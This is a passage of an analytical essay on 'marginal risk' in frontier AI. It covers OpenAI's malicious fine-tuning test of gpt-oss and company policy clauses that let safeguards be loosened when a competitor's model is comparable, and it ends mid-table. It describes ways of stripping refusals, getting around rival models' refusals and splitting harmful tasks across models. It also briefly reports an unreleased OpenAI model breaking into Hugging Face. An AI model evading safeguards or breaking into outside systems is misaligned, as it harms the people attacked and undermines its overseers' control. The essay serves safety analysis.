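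### Whether a second dangerous model adds anything

Marlow's figure of 2 depends on the assumption that nearly everyone who would misuse its model can and will use the rival's instead. If only half of them could, the rival's model alone would lead to about 30 attacks a year, and Marlow's release would add more than 20. Williams and colleagues name three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable competitor's.

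An available substitute lowers a model's marginal risk only if misusers know about the substitute. A man who wants revenge on a former employer, for example, might have only ever used Marlow's hosted service. If it refuses to help him break into the company's network, he might give up because he has never heard of the open-weight model that would have helped. If Marlow drops the refusal because that substitute exists, he gets the help. Williams and colleagues consider this condition questionable, and note that a misuser may pick a well-known model over a more dangerous one.

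An intelligence agency's hackers, by contrast, follow new releases closely, so the condition is much more plausible for the people who worry governments most than for impulsive amateurs. Publicity also makes it more plausible, and the developer may create some of that publicity itself. When a developer explains that it is loosening a restriction because a named open model is just as capable, it tells everyone where to find the substitute.

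Switching to the other model also has to be easy. It is for the image generators in Kapoor and colleagues' example, many of which run on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 is much harder to run, with 64 processors recommended, whereas a person with a browser and a credit card can start using a hosted service within minutes. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one is a likely exception.

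Others can do some of the work of switching for misusers. Concordia AI and Z.ai distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to run. Those users would still need hardware, but not expertise. If a company hosted the altered model, they could do without the hardware too, though they would have to trust the company with their requests. Switching can therefore get easier long after an open model comes out, and an assessment made on the day of release may overstate the difficulty a few months later.

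The last condition is that misusers gain nothing from having both models. Suppose each of two models finds 60 of the 100 flaws in a piece of software. If both find the same 60, the second adds nothing. If only 40 are the same, an attacker with both models finds 60 + 60 − 40 = 80. Each model scores 60 in either case, so a tester cannot tell from equal benchmark scores whether this condition holds. The tester would have to run both models on the same tasks and count the tasks that at least one of them solves.

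Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, and it is the only one of the three for which they cite an experiment. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks into parts and gave each part to the model best suited to it. Together, a capable model with safeguards and a weaker one without them produced harmful results at much higher rates than either did alone.

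The experiment is evidence that the condition matters, but it also weakens the case for keeping safeguards. The capable model only had to do harmless-looking parts of the work, so its refusals did not stop the misuse. Anyone who can use the safeguarded model already gets some of the benefit of combining it with an open one, and lowering the safeguards adds only the rest. The combination would be new to people whom a vetted tier shuts out completely.

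All three conditions concern people seeking help with something harmful. The conditions give a company something to check, but how often they hold is a matter of judgment, since GovAI's ratings of "questionable" and "unlikely" are not measurements. For a restriction on hacking ability, the conditions probably come close to holding for a well-funded criminal group, except for the gains from combining models, and often fail for a lone amateur.

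### Accidents and loss of control

Someone who wants to do harm will look for the most useful model available, but a person harmed by a chatbot's bad medical advice was just using the model at hand. The existence of a less safe model elsewhere does not protect that person. Accident risk therefore grows with the number of people using poorly safeguarded models, even when misuse risk stays the same.

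Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people. Marlow has 5 million users and better protections. If Marlow lowers its protections to the rival's level and its rate of serious harm rises from practically zero to one in 100,000, it will harm another 50 people a year. The increase would be smaller only if some of Marlow's users would otherwise have gone to the rival. Williams and colleagues extend this reasoning to structural risks, which arise when models change the institutions and incentives around them and might also grow with each additional deployment.

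The risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it, depends more on the number of models. If one model has a 1% chance of causing loss of control and a second has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost double. Several escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. But the risks may be far from independent, because developers use similar methods. If the whole danger came from a flaw that either every model has or none has, a second model would add almost no risk.

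The post *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, compares AI developers to laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. If a laboratory's poor security gives it a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, its conduct does not become acceptable just because another laboratory is equally careless. The comparison works well for accidents, since each laboratory can leak, but less well for misuse. According to Williams and colleagues, people in biosecurity do sometimes treat the added risk of another laboratory as fairly low when several already work with the same virus, but under strict regulatory oversight that frontier AI lacks.

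The post also argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the total risk must be large. A reader replied with a counterexample. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and there is a 90% chance that the first to build one has failed to make it safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.28%, with three, so the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points.

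The author accepted the correction and replied that the original reasoning is more accurate when the risk is smaller. If each model carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, a second model adds nearly its full risk, but at 80% each, a third adds little because disaster is already so likely. For independent risks like these, the excuse that one more model hardly matters is therefore strongest when the total danger is intolerable.

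### The case for a relative baseline

If a company keeps a restriction after an equivalent model is freely available, the restriction still burdens its users but may no longer protect them. The company can't easily justify it by the danger of the ability itself, because the restriction no longer controls who has that ability. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that real-world threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

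This defence is sound for deliberate misuse, provided the three conditions roughly hold for the people the restriction is meant to stop. It gives no reason to relax protections against accidents. The complaint about being handicapped shows that safety measures put a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone, which is a reason to want common rules, but it doesn't show that a release is safe.

The company also has to get the comparison right. Williams and colleagues divide this comparison into three judgments: whether the other model has the dangerous capability, whether its safeguards are weaker, and whether loosening the company's own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. A developer may overrate a competitor's model because of its advertising, or underrate safeguards that the competitor keeps confidential, and commercial pressure makes both mistakes more tempting.

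These doubts are much more serious when the competitor's model is closed. Marlow can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run the same tests on it as on its own model. It can also count on the open model remaining available, whereas a competitor could strengthen the safeguards on a hosted model next month, and Marlow would then have loosened its restriction to match a risk that no longer existed. The case for a relative baseline is therefore strongest when an open model catches up, and considerably weaker when the competitor is a closed model with careless safeguards.

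### Aviation and asbestos

Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade its regulator to accept weaker precautions by pointing to a rival's higher death toll. Aviation uses absolute limits instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the American limit as one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable whatever other plants do.

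The airline comparison is persuasive for accidents, because keeping one airline's planes safe protects its passengers even if every other airline is reckless. It is weak for misuse, because restricting a hacking model may protect nobody if attackers can download an equally capable one. Absolute limits also require a way to estimate absolute risk, and AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for it.

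Transport regulators sometimes use relative standards. European rules include GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues mention it as a principle related to marginal risk. But GAMAB compares a new system with the state of the art, not with the least careful competitor. A new signalling system also typically replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model is added to those already in use, so two equally dangerous models can do more harm than one.

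The asbestos analogy is closer to the problem of a second dangerous model. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the mines protected its workers. Each mine's operator can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, because exposure at the other four was more than enough. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable, setting aside the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct.

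So a marginal risk of zero might not be a defence in court for an AI company. Williams and colleagues think the legal risk is greatest when several models contribute to harming one person, such as with faked intimate images, or when a company recognised a risk and later weakened its protections because a competitor had. In the second case, the company's earlier safeguards would make it hard to call the harm unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues present this as a possible risk, not a full analysis. The comparison with the mines is also inexact, because the mines harmed their workers directly, while a misused model harms people through someone else's crime.

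Even if courts accepted the analogy, it would not show that keeping a restriction prevents harm. In the example, masks at the fifth mine would have saved nobody as long as the other four provided none. Holding all five liable makes sense because it gives each of them a reason to provide masks, and masks at all five would have saved the worker. The analogy therefore supports rules that bind every developer at once, most strongly before anyone has published the weights.

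## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss against existing open models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it and compared the result with open models already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which is probably the fullest published attempt to decide a weight release by marginal risk.

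Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases to what they call differential harm, the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. This is marginal risk measured against a post-AI baseline, with test scores as a proxy for harm. They reason that OpenAI cannot rely on filters and monitoring after releasing the weights, so they should judge the model by how much it adds to what people already have. But the same fact is at least as good a reason to examine absolute risk closely, since nobody can recall the model if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

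According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, it means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It answered no to both questions.

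### How the test worked

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refuses unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues instead considered an attacker with machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch.

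OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. It then trained two specialised versions, one on biology, using a web browser and material from experts, and the other on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High, so a model weaker than o3 should be below High too. They also treated this version of o3 as an upper bound on what attackers could get by tricking the hosted one. If the hosted model's safeguards work, attackers get less from it than this baseline assumes, so the comparison understates the marginal risk of the release.

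### The biology scores

Wallace and colleagues used four main tests, with these results in per cent:

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after biology training | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' unwritten knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 |
| Long answers about biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
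| Errors in published lab protocols | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 |

The zero reflects refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. After training, gpt-oss scored higher than every open rival on three of the tests, and on the long answers the differences were within the noise. It did not clearly beat o3 on any of the tests. The paper's text puts it one point ahead of o3 on unwritten knowledge, while the model card and Zhang both put o3 slightly ahead, but such a small difference hardly matters.

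Experts scored well above every model on the two protocol tests, with baselines of 54% for published protocols (ProtocolQA) and 36.4% for unpublished ones. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, reported that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The judgement that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended heavily on one kind of task.

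SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than R1 with a browser. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and on longer design tasks, and overall found it less reliable and thorough than o3. It did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after testing had finished.

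### The hacking scores

Extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and OpenAI scored the trained version three points below o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack unaided. Most failures came from lapses in general competence, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

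An attacker can also keep trying, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

The researchers compared the hacking version of gpt-oss only with o3, so the study contains no estimate of how much gpt-oss added to the hacking ability of open models. For hacking, the decision to release rested on absolute capability. That was reasonable for a model that scored zero on simulated networks. It would not be a precedent for releasing a model that can build working exploits by itself, as GLM-5.3 could a year later.

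### Whether the release added biological capability

Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities", though not enough to move the frontier much. Later accounts each give half of this finding. Zhang reports that the release could add new biorisk capabilities, while Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that OpenAI found no "substantially" greater danger than existing models posed. The "no" in the model card means that OpenAI judged the gain insignificant, not that it found none.

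The best evidence of a gain comes from the test on unpublished protocols, where both the released gpt-oss and the trained version scored higher than all three open rivals by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI had commissioned the protocols from scientists who had used them in the laboratory, so the rivals could not have trained on the answers. But the test has only 52 questions, so the trained model's 7.3-point lead over R1 is a difference of about four questions.

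### Which way the unequal treatment cuts

OpenAI used prompts that got around the rival models' refusals, but it did not give those models the extra training or, in its own tests, a browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that these omissions underestimate what an attacker could do with the rival models. This makes the advantage of gpt-oss, and so the risk of releasing it, look larger than it is, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the advantage was small.

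The scores allow a rough estimate of the size of this bias. On unwritten knowledge, gpt-oss without refusals scored 67.0. A browser raised that to 75.4, and the biology training then raised it to 75.7. If R1 gained the same 8.7 points, it would reach 77.4 and overtake gpt-oss. On the unpublished protocols, the same two steps raised gpt-oss from 23.7 to 25.7. The same 2-point gain would bring R1 to 20.4, still more than 5 points behind. Unequal treatment could therefore account for the whole lead on the first test but probably not on the second, though R1 might gain more or less than gpt-oss did.

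*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, independently supports the idea that unmodified open models look weaker than they are. The researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and found that dangerous capabilities rose substantially, with larger increases in larger models. Some of the increase came from removing refusals, which OpenAI's prompts had already got around.

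The comparison also favours the release because it leaves out how easy each model is to run and fine-tune, which Wallace and colleagues list among the factors they did not measure. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, while Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, needs far more memory. People who could not run Kimi K2 therefore gained more from gpt-oss than the difference in scores between the two models. This matters little for the well-funded attacker Wallace and colleagues had in mind, who could run either model, but it matters more for anyone with less money.

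In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi argued that the study's more important omission was the help gpt-oss gives to other developers. They can train their own models on its outputs, including its written reasoning, which thezvi predicted would lead to stronger open models sooner. Thezvi thought this effect made the release a huge mistake, even leaving direct misuse aside. The study cannot test the prediction because it compares gpt-oss with models available on release day, and the effect would show up in the next generation of rivals.

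How OpenAI tested rival models doesn't affect whether gpt-oss itself was below High. The risk to that conclusion is that OpenAI did not test gpt-oss at its full capability. Wallace and colleagues note that they used small training sets and simple tools, and that an attacker might restore biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biological data, which suggests that restoring the material might not help much. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight count as High at about 25%, but still thought the release made people safer on balance.

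### How much counts as substantial

Neither the paper nor the model card specifies how many points or extra attacks would have counted as a significant advance. Looking at the same charts, thezvi saw "a potentially substantial jump" on at least one test. The study cannot settle that disagreement, because scores on biology questions do not convert into expected harm.

The rule combines an absolute limit with a limit on how much a release may add, and it applies both to the maliciously trained version. Thezvi mostly approved of it, on the condition that different results would have stopped the release. Outsiders can check that condition only if the developer states in advance which results would stop a release.

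In one of its 17 recommendations, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. METR suggested that a developer could at least show its thresholds to outside reviewers before testing starts. Doing so would still have left "significantly advance" undefined, because the exchange was only about High.

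Without a defined limit, small gains can add up. On the unpublished protocols, the trained gpt-oss was 7.3 points ahead of the best open rival. If two later developers each beat the best open model by the same margin, and each called the gain small, the top score would still rise from 25.7 to 33.0 and then 40.3, past the expert baseline of 36.4. Wallace and colleagues warn of this kind of series and therefore recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

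### A baseline that moved during the study

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. In tests of unwritten knowledge, adding them cut the trained gpt-oss model's lead over the best open rival from 7.0 points to 1.1. OpenAI cited the two new models as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

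Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's approach uses a baseline that changes as other models are released, depends on the company's internal frameworks and lacks external oversight. A changing baseline is not a flaw in itself, since a comparison that ignored Kimi K2 would have misdescribed what people could download in August. It becomes a problem because OpenAI also chose the tests, the size of an acceptable gain and the release date. A developer with that much control can lower its marginal risk by waiting for someone else to release a model first.

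The complaint about oversight is only partly fair, because METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training on protocol errors and a new test whose answers were not online. Steven Adler, whom thezvi quotes, praised the company for publishing which advice it took and which it refused.

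However, the reviewers had no say over the release. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and it did not evaluate the merits of publishing the weights. Under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's published account of the review. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI also did not test some routes to harm. For example, METR says a biology start-up could heavily retrain gpt-oss for its own work and then publish the improved weights.

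OpenAI comes closest to answering Özcan and colleagues in its replies to METR. It defends weighing several kinds of evidence to reach a judgement, which is sensible when the tests are this noisy, but it does not explain why outsiders should trust a judgement whose criteria they cannot see.

### Later open-weight releases

The comparison was out of date within weeks. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for checking content against a written policy. The technical report uses the underlying gpt-oss models as the baseline for safety evaluations. This baseline can show whether the new models are less safe than their predecessors, but not what they add to the other models available for download.

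In the tests described in earlier sections, government institutes, Epoch AI and Anthropic evaluated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026, after Z.ai had published the weights. Their results can help a company decide whether to loosen a restriction on a closed model, but they came too late to inform Z.ai's decisions to publish.

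## Rules that lower a restriction once a comparable model is available

Most leading AI developers publish a safety policy that describes the abilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. Some policies also cover what the company may do when another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Thirteen organisations had published a policy by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Limiting a model to vetted users is also a safeguard, so a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards can let it open a restricted model to more users.

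OpenAI and Anthropic keep their definition of a dangerous model fixed, but allow themselves to relax the safeguards on such a model if a competitor's are weaker. Microsoft compares a model with others when assessing how dangerous it is, as Meta did until April 2026, so a model's danger rating can fall once someone else publishes a similar one. A company that reclassifies a model this way doesn't have to justify an exception, as it would if it relaxed the safeguards on a model it still called dangerous.

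### OpenAI's conditions

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, contained nothing about competitors' models. OpenAI added a section headed "Marginal risk" in April 2025. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. High is the level OpenAI tested gpt-oss against. Critical is the level above it, which OpenAI reserves for new routes to severe harm "with no ready precedent", according to the policy extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on these conditions:

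1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has such a system without comparable safeguards.
2. It has assessed that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out. OpenAI had summarised the conditions in its announcement but left out the promise to share information, the part that would let outsiders check the rest.

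The condition about confirmation requires the other system only to reach the same level, not to match OpenAI's model. If High begins at 50 points on a hacking test, a competitor's model that scores 55 and an OpenAI model that scores 90 are both High. Read literally, the clause would even let OpenAI cite a competitor's High model to justify weaker safeguards on its own Critical model, although the phrase "adjust accordingly" suggests that OpenAI would go no further than the competitor's level warrants. The condition about overall risk covers whether an attacker gains anything from the difference between 55 and 90, but OpenAI has not put a number on "meaningfully".

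Almost any hosted service with a working filter is more protective than an open-weight model, because users can remove the open-weight model's refusals. If the other model is open-weight, OpenAI could therefore loosen a hosted model a great deal and still meet the requirement to stay more protective. It could hardly publish the weights, because users could then remove its own safeguards just as easily. This distinction is sensible because nobody can recall published weights, though nothing in the wording suggests that OpenAI intended it.

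The clause works alongside a fixed baseline. In biology, OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A new open-weight model cannot change that baseline, so it cannot move an OpenAI model out of High. If OpenAI relaxed the safeguards, it would still class the model as dangerous, and it would have to announce that it had relaxed them. OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss, which it judged to be below High.

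OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework in the autumn of 2026. In May 2026 it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, without mentioning the clause on marginal risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, used a stronger word, calling the plan a rewrite. On 1 September OpenAI applied the framework again, and its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

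OpenAI responded to Astra by adding safeguards, including new monitoring of models during training and testing, which it estimated uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Overhead like this makes a clause that permits lower safeguards more attractive. But this monitoring protects against the company's own model misbehaving, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face. Careless monitoring at another laboratory would not have made that break-in any less harmful. Dropping such monitoring because a competitor is lax should therefore fail OpenAI's own condition about overall risk.

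### Anthropic's clause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was racing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic promised to do so only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it introduced a much broader clause, which was still in version 2.2, the version METR listed as current in December 2025.

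Under the broader clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and so poses a serious risk to the world. If it did, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's clause is easier to trigger than OpenAI's, partly because the other developer need not have passed the threshold yet. Being "on track to imminently pass" it is enough. Anthropic can therefore loosen a restriction based on a forecast, and forecasts about open models have a poor record, as the prediction that their lag would vanish by December 2026 showed. If the expected model is late, Anthropic's model is the easiest source of the dangerous ability in the meantime.

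The clause also differs from OpenAI's in how it handles the added risk. OpenAI has to assess that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Anthropic's text gives as a reason for acting that the increase attributable to Anthropic "would be small", as if this followed from the competitor's conduct. But the size of the increase also depends on whether misusers know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from having both. The clause also doesn't require Anthropic to stay more protective than the other developer.

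Anthropic promises to seek regulation, and OpenAI's clause has no similar promise. Anthropic's promise is reasonable, because rules for every developer might reduce the total danger when one company's safeguards no longer reduce it much. But Anthropic could keep the promise and still fail to get a law passed, and its lower safeguards would be in force in the meantime.

### Google DeepMind's narrower rule on theft

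In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a sentence to its policy that made its adoption of safety protocols partly dependent on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed the sentence that September, but kept a remark that some measures do much less good unless the whole industry applies them. It also kept a rule that allows it to adjust the recommended level of security (protection of the weights against theft) if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

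Relaxing the security around model weights is the easiest of the company rules to defend when the comparable model is open-weight, because a thief gains very little by stealing the equivalent of a free download. The argument doesn't apply to the refusals and filters on a hosted service, which also protect ordinary users from accidents and stop people who would never look for a download. It is also weaker if the comparable model is closed but poorly secured, because a thief would still have to steal one of the two models.

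Google DeepMind's test of comparability is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, since two models on the same side of a threshold can still have meaningfully different capabilities. Its procedure is lighter, because the passage does not require Google DeepMind to announce an adjustment or to stay ahead of the other developer. The passage also allows security to be lowered if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, even when no comparable model is available.

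### Meta's "uniquely enable" test and its replacement

Meta's first policy, from February 2025, set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model was Critical only if the attack would not happen without that particular model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied this test in practice.

If two developers publish equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model is Critical under a literal reading of the test, because an attacker could use the other one instead. The operators of the five asbestos mines could have made the same defence. The policy also covered only models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones, so a Meta model that only matched a competitor's could fall outside it.

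Meta replaced the test on 7 April 2026 in version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta now mainly assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute to" an attack, which it defines as being a material factor in the attack. A model can meet this definition even if the attacker could have used another model. The policy now also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and any model likely to be as advanced as one Meta has already found to contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack.

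The new baseline mostly excludes modern AI. Meta includes an outcome only if people could not already achieve it, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and no general-purpose AI, so the release of another company's open-weight model does not affect the comparison. Some comparisons with existing AI remain, however. One part of the definition of Critical still uses the phrase "uniquely enable", and when Meta measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, the control group may use existing AI models. Such a study could show that a new model adds nothing to what open models offer, even though it adds a lot to what people could do without AI. Meta does not specify which result should count.

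While Meta made its test harder to escape, it also softened what follows from failing it:

| Risk level | Action in 2025 | Action since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

This loosens the restriction on hosted models, since a model rated High can now be released if its filters are good enough. It changes much less for open weights. Meta's safeguards must bring the risk down to moderate or lower, and for an open release Meta assumes that attackers can retrain the model, so refusals alone would not stop them.

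GLM-5.3 is a case where the two tests would probably give different results. In the 2026 framework, one sign that a model is High is that it can write working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. GLM-5.3 has produced working exploits for Firefox. A Meta model with the same ability would plausibly be High, and Meta could then not publish its weights without safeguards that survive retraining, even though anyone can download GLM-5.3. Under the 2025 wording, the availability of GLM-5.3 would have been a strong argument that Meta's model did not uniquely enable anything.

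### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's February 2025 policy sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk, taking into account how much a model adds to currently available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". That phrase covers only models people can download, so this post-AI baseline excludes a competitor's badly guarded hosted model. When an open model catches up, Microsoft's model adds less, and its risk level may fall.

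How far a model's risk level would fall is uncertain, because Microsoft treats the comparison with available models as one factor among several in what it calls a holistic assessment. Its descriptions of the levels could support either a low or a critical rating. A model is low-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives only information that is already public, which might include anything an open model will produce. But a model is critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for an unskilled attacker, and Microsoft doesn't specify a baseline for that level.

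Amazon's thresholds refer to material help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues think "existing tools" might include open-weight models. If so, Amazon's thresholds rise each time a better open model appears, but if the phrase covers only things like search engines, they stay roughly where they are. This ambiguity leaves Amazon largely free to choose an interpretation after it knows the test results.

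### Whether companies have relied on these rules

Outsiders could tell when a company had used only some of these rules. OpenAI has to announce that it is using its clause, and Anthropic could hardly keep its promise to campaign for regulation without the public noticing. But if Microsoft gave a model a lower risk level partly because of an open competitor, an outsider would see only the level. The absence of announcements is therefore reasonable evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, but weak evidence that Microsoft or Amazon has not used its own rule.

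A company may also choose not to use a clause even when it is entitled to. Williams and colleagues mention that stricter safeguards can win customers and partners, prepare a company for future regulation and protect its reputation after an incident. Lowering them publicly puts those advantages at risk, so a requirement to give public notice further discourages a company from using the clause.

Meta did publish the weights of a leading model on 15 October 2026, when it released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight version of its Muse Spark model. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta based the decision on the model having met the thresholds that its framework requires for release. It did not argue that similar models were already available. By then Meta was referring to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so the April rules may no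 longer have been in force.

Even when a company justifies a release in absolute terms, the release affects companies that judge their models relative to what is already available. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but runs on two desktop computers, which makes it a practical substitute for many more people than Kimi K3. Another developer could now count it among existing open-weight models when assessing how much risk its own model adds. Williams and colleagues had noticed this connection in Meta's earlier policy, under which Meta also weighed benefits when deciding whether to release a model. A model that Meta releases partly because it is useful becomes part of the baseline for companies that consider only risk.

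### What European and Californian rules allow

The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act covers safety mitigations, such as refusals and filters, in Commitment 5 and security mitigations in Commitment 6. Williams and colleagues read the Code as apparently allowing a company to take open models into account when deciding how strongly to protect its weights. It is less clear whether the company may do the same for safety mitigations. The Code's position on security thus resembles Google DeepMind's rule and has the same justification.

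Another part of the Code, Measure 4.1, makes automatic reclassification harder. The measure, which METR reproduces, requires companies that sign the Code to define measurable tiers of systemic risk based on a model's capabilities. These tiers classify the risk a model poses and are separate from the access tiers described earlier. A new open-weight model does not change what a closed model can do, so the closed model would stay in the same tier if tiers were defined purely by capability. But companies may add other measures, including risk estimates, which could fall when a substitute appears. A company that wanted its tiers to depend on competitors would probably have to include the comparison in those additional measures.

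California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework includes a clause like OpenAI's, the developer has to follow that clause's conditions, so skipping the public notice could break the law. But developers write their own frameworks, and the passage METR quotes does not stop them from writing permissive ones.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to address its legal obligations in California and the EU, and described the Preparedness Framework as also covering internal practices that go beyond the law. A condition that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore have less legal force. The governance document covers, among other things, the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Like Meta's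 new test, this is about contribution, so a model could meet it even if the attacker could have used another model instead.

### One model under three rules

Return to Marlow, the fictional company, which offers a hacking model only to vetted security firms. Its filters are not good enough to stop determined attackers, which is why it vets customers. The model scores 80 on a test of building exploits, and any score above 50 counts as High. In March another developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 60. In September it publishes one that scores 80. Marlow's position depends on whose rule it has adopted:

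| Rule | March: open model scores 60 | September: open model scores 80 |
|---|---|---|
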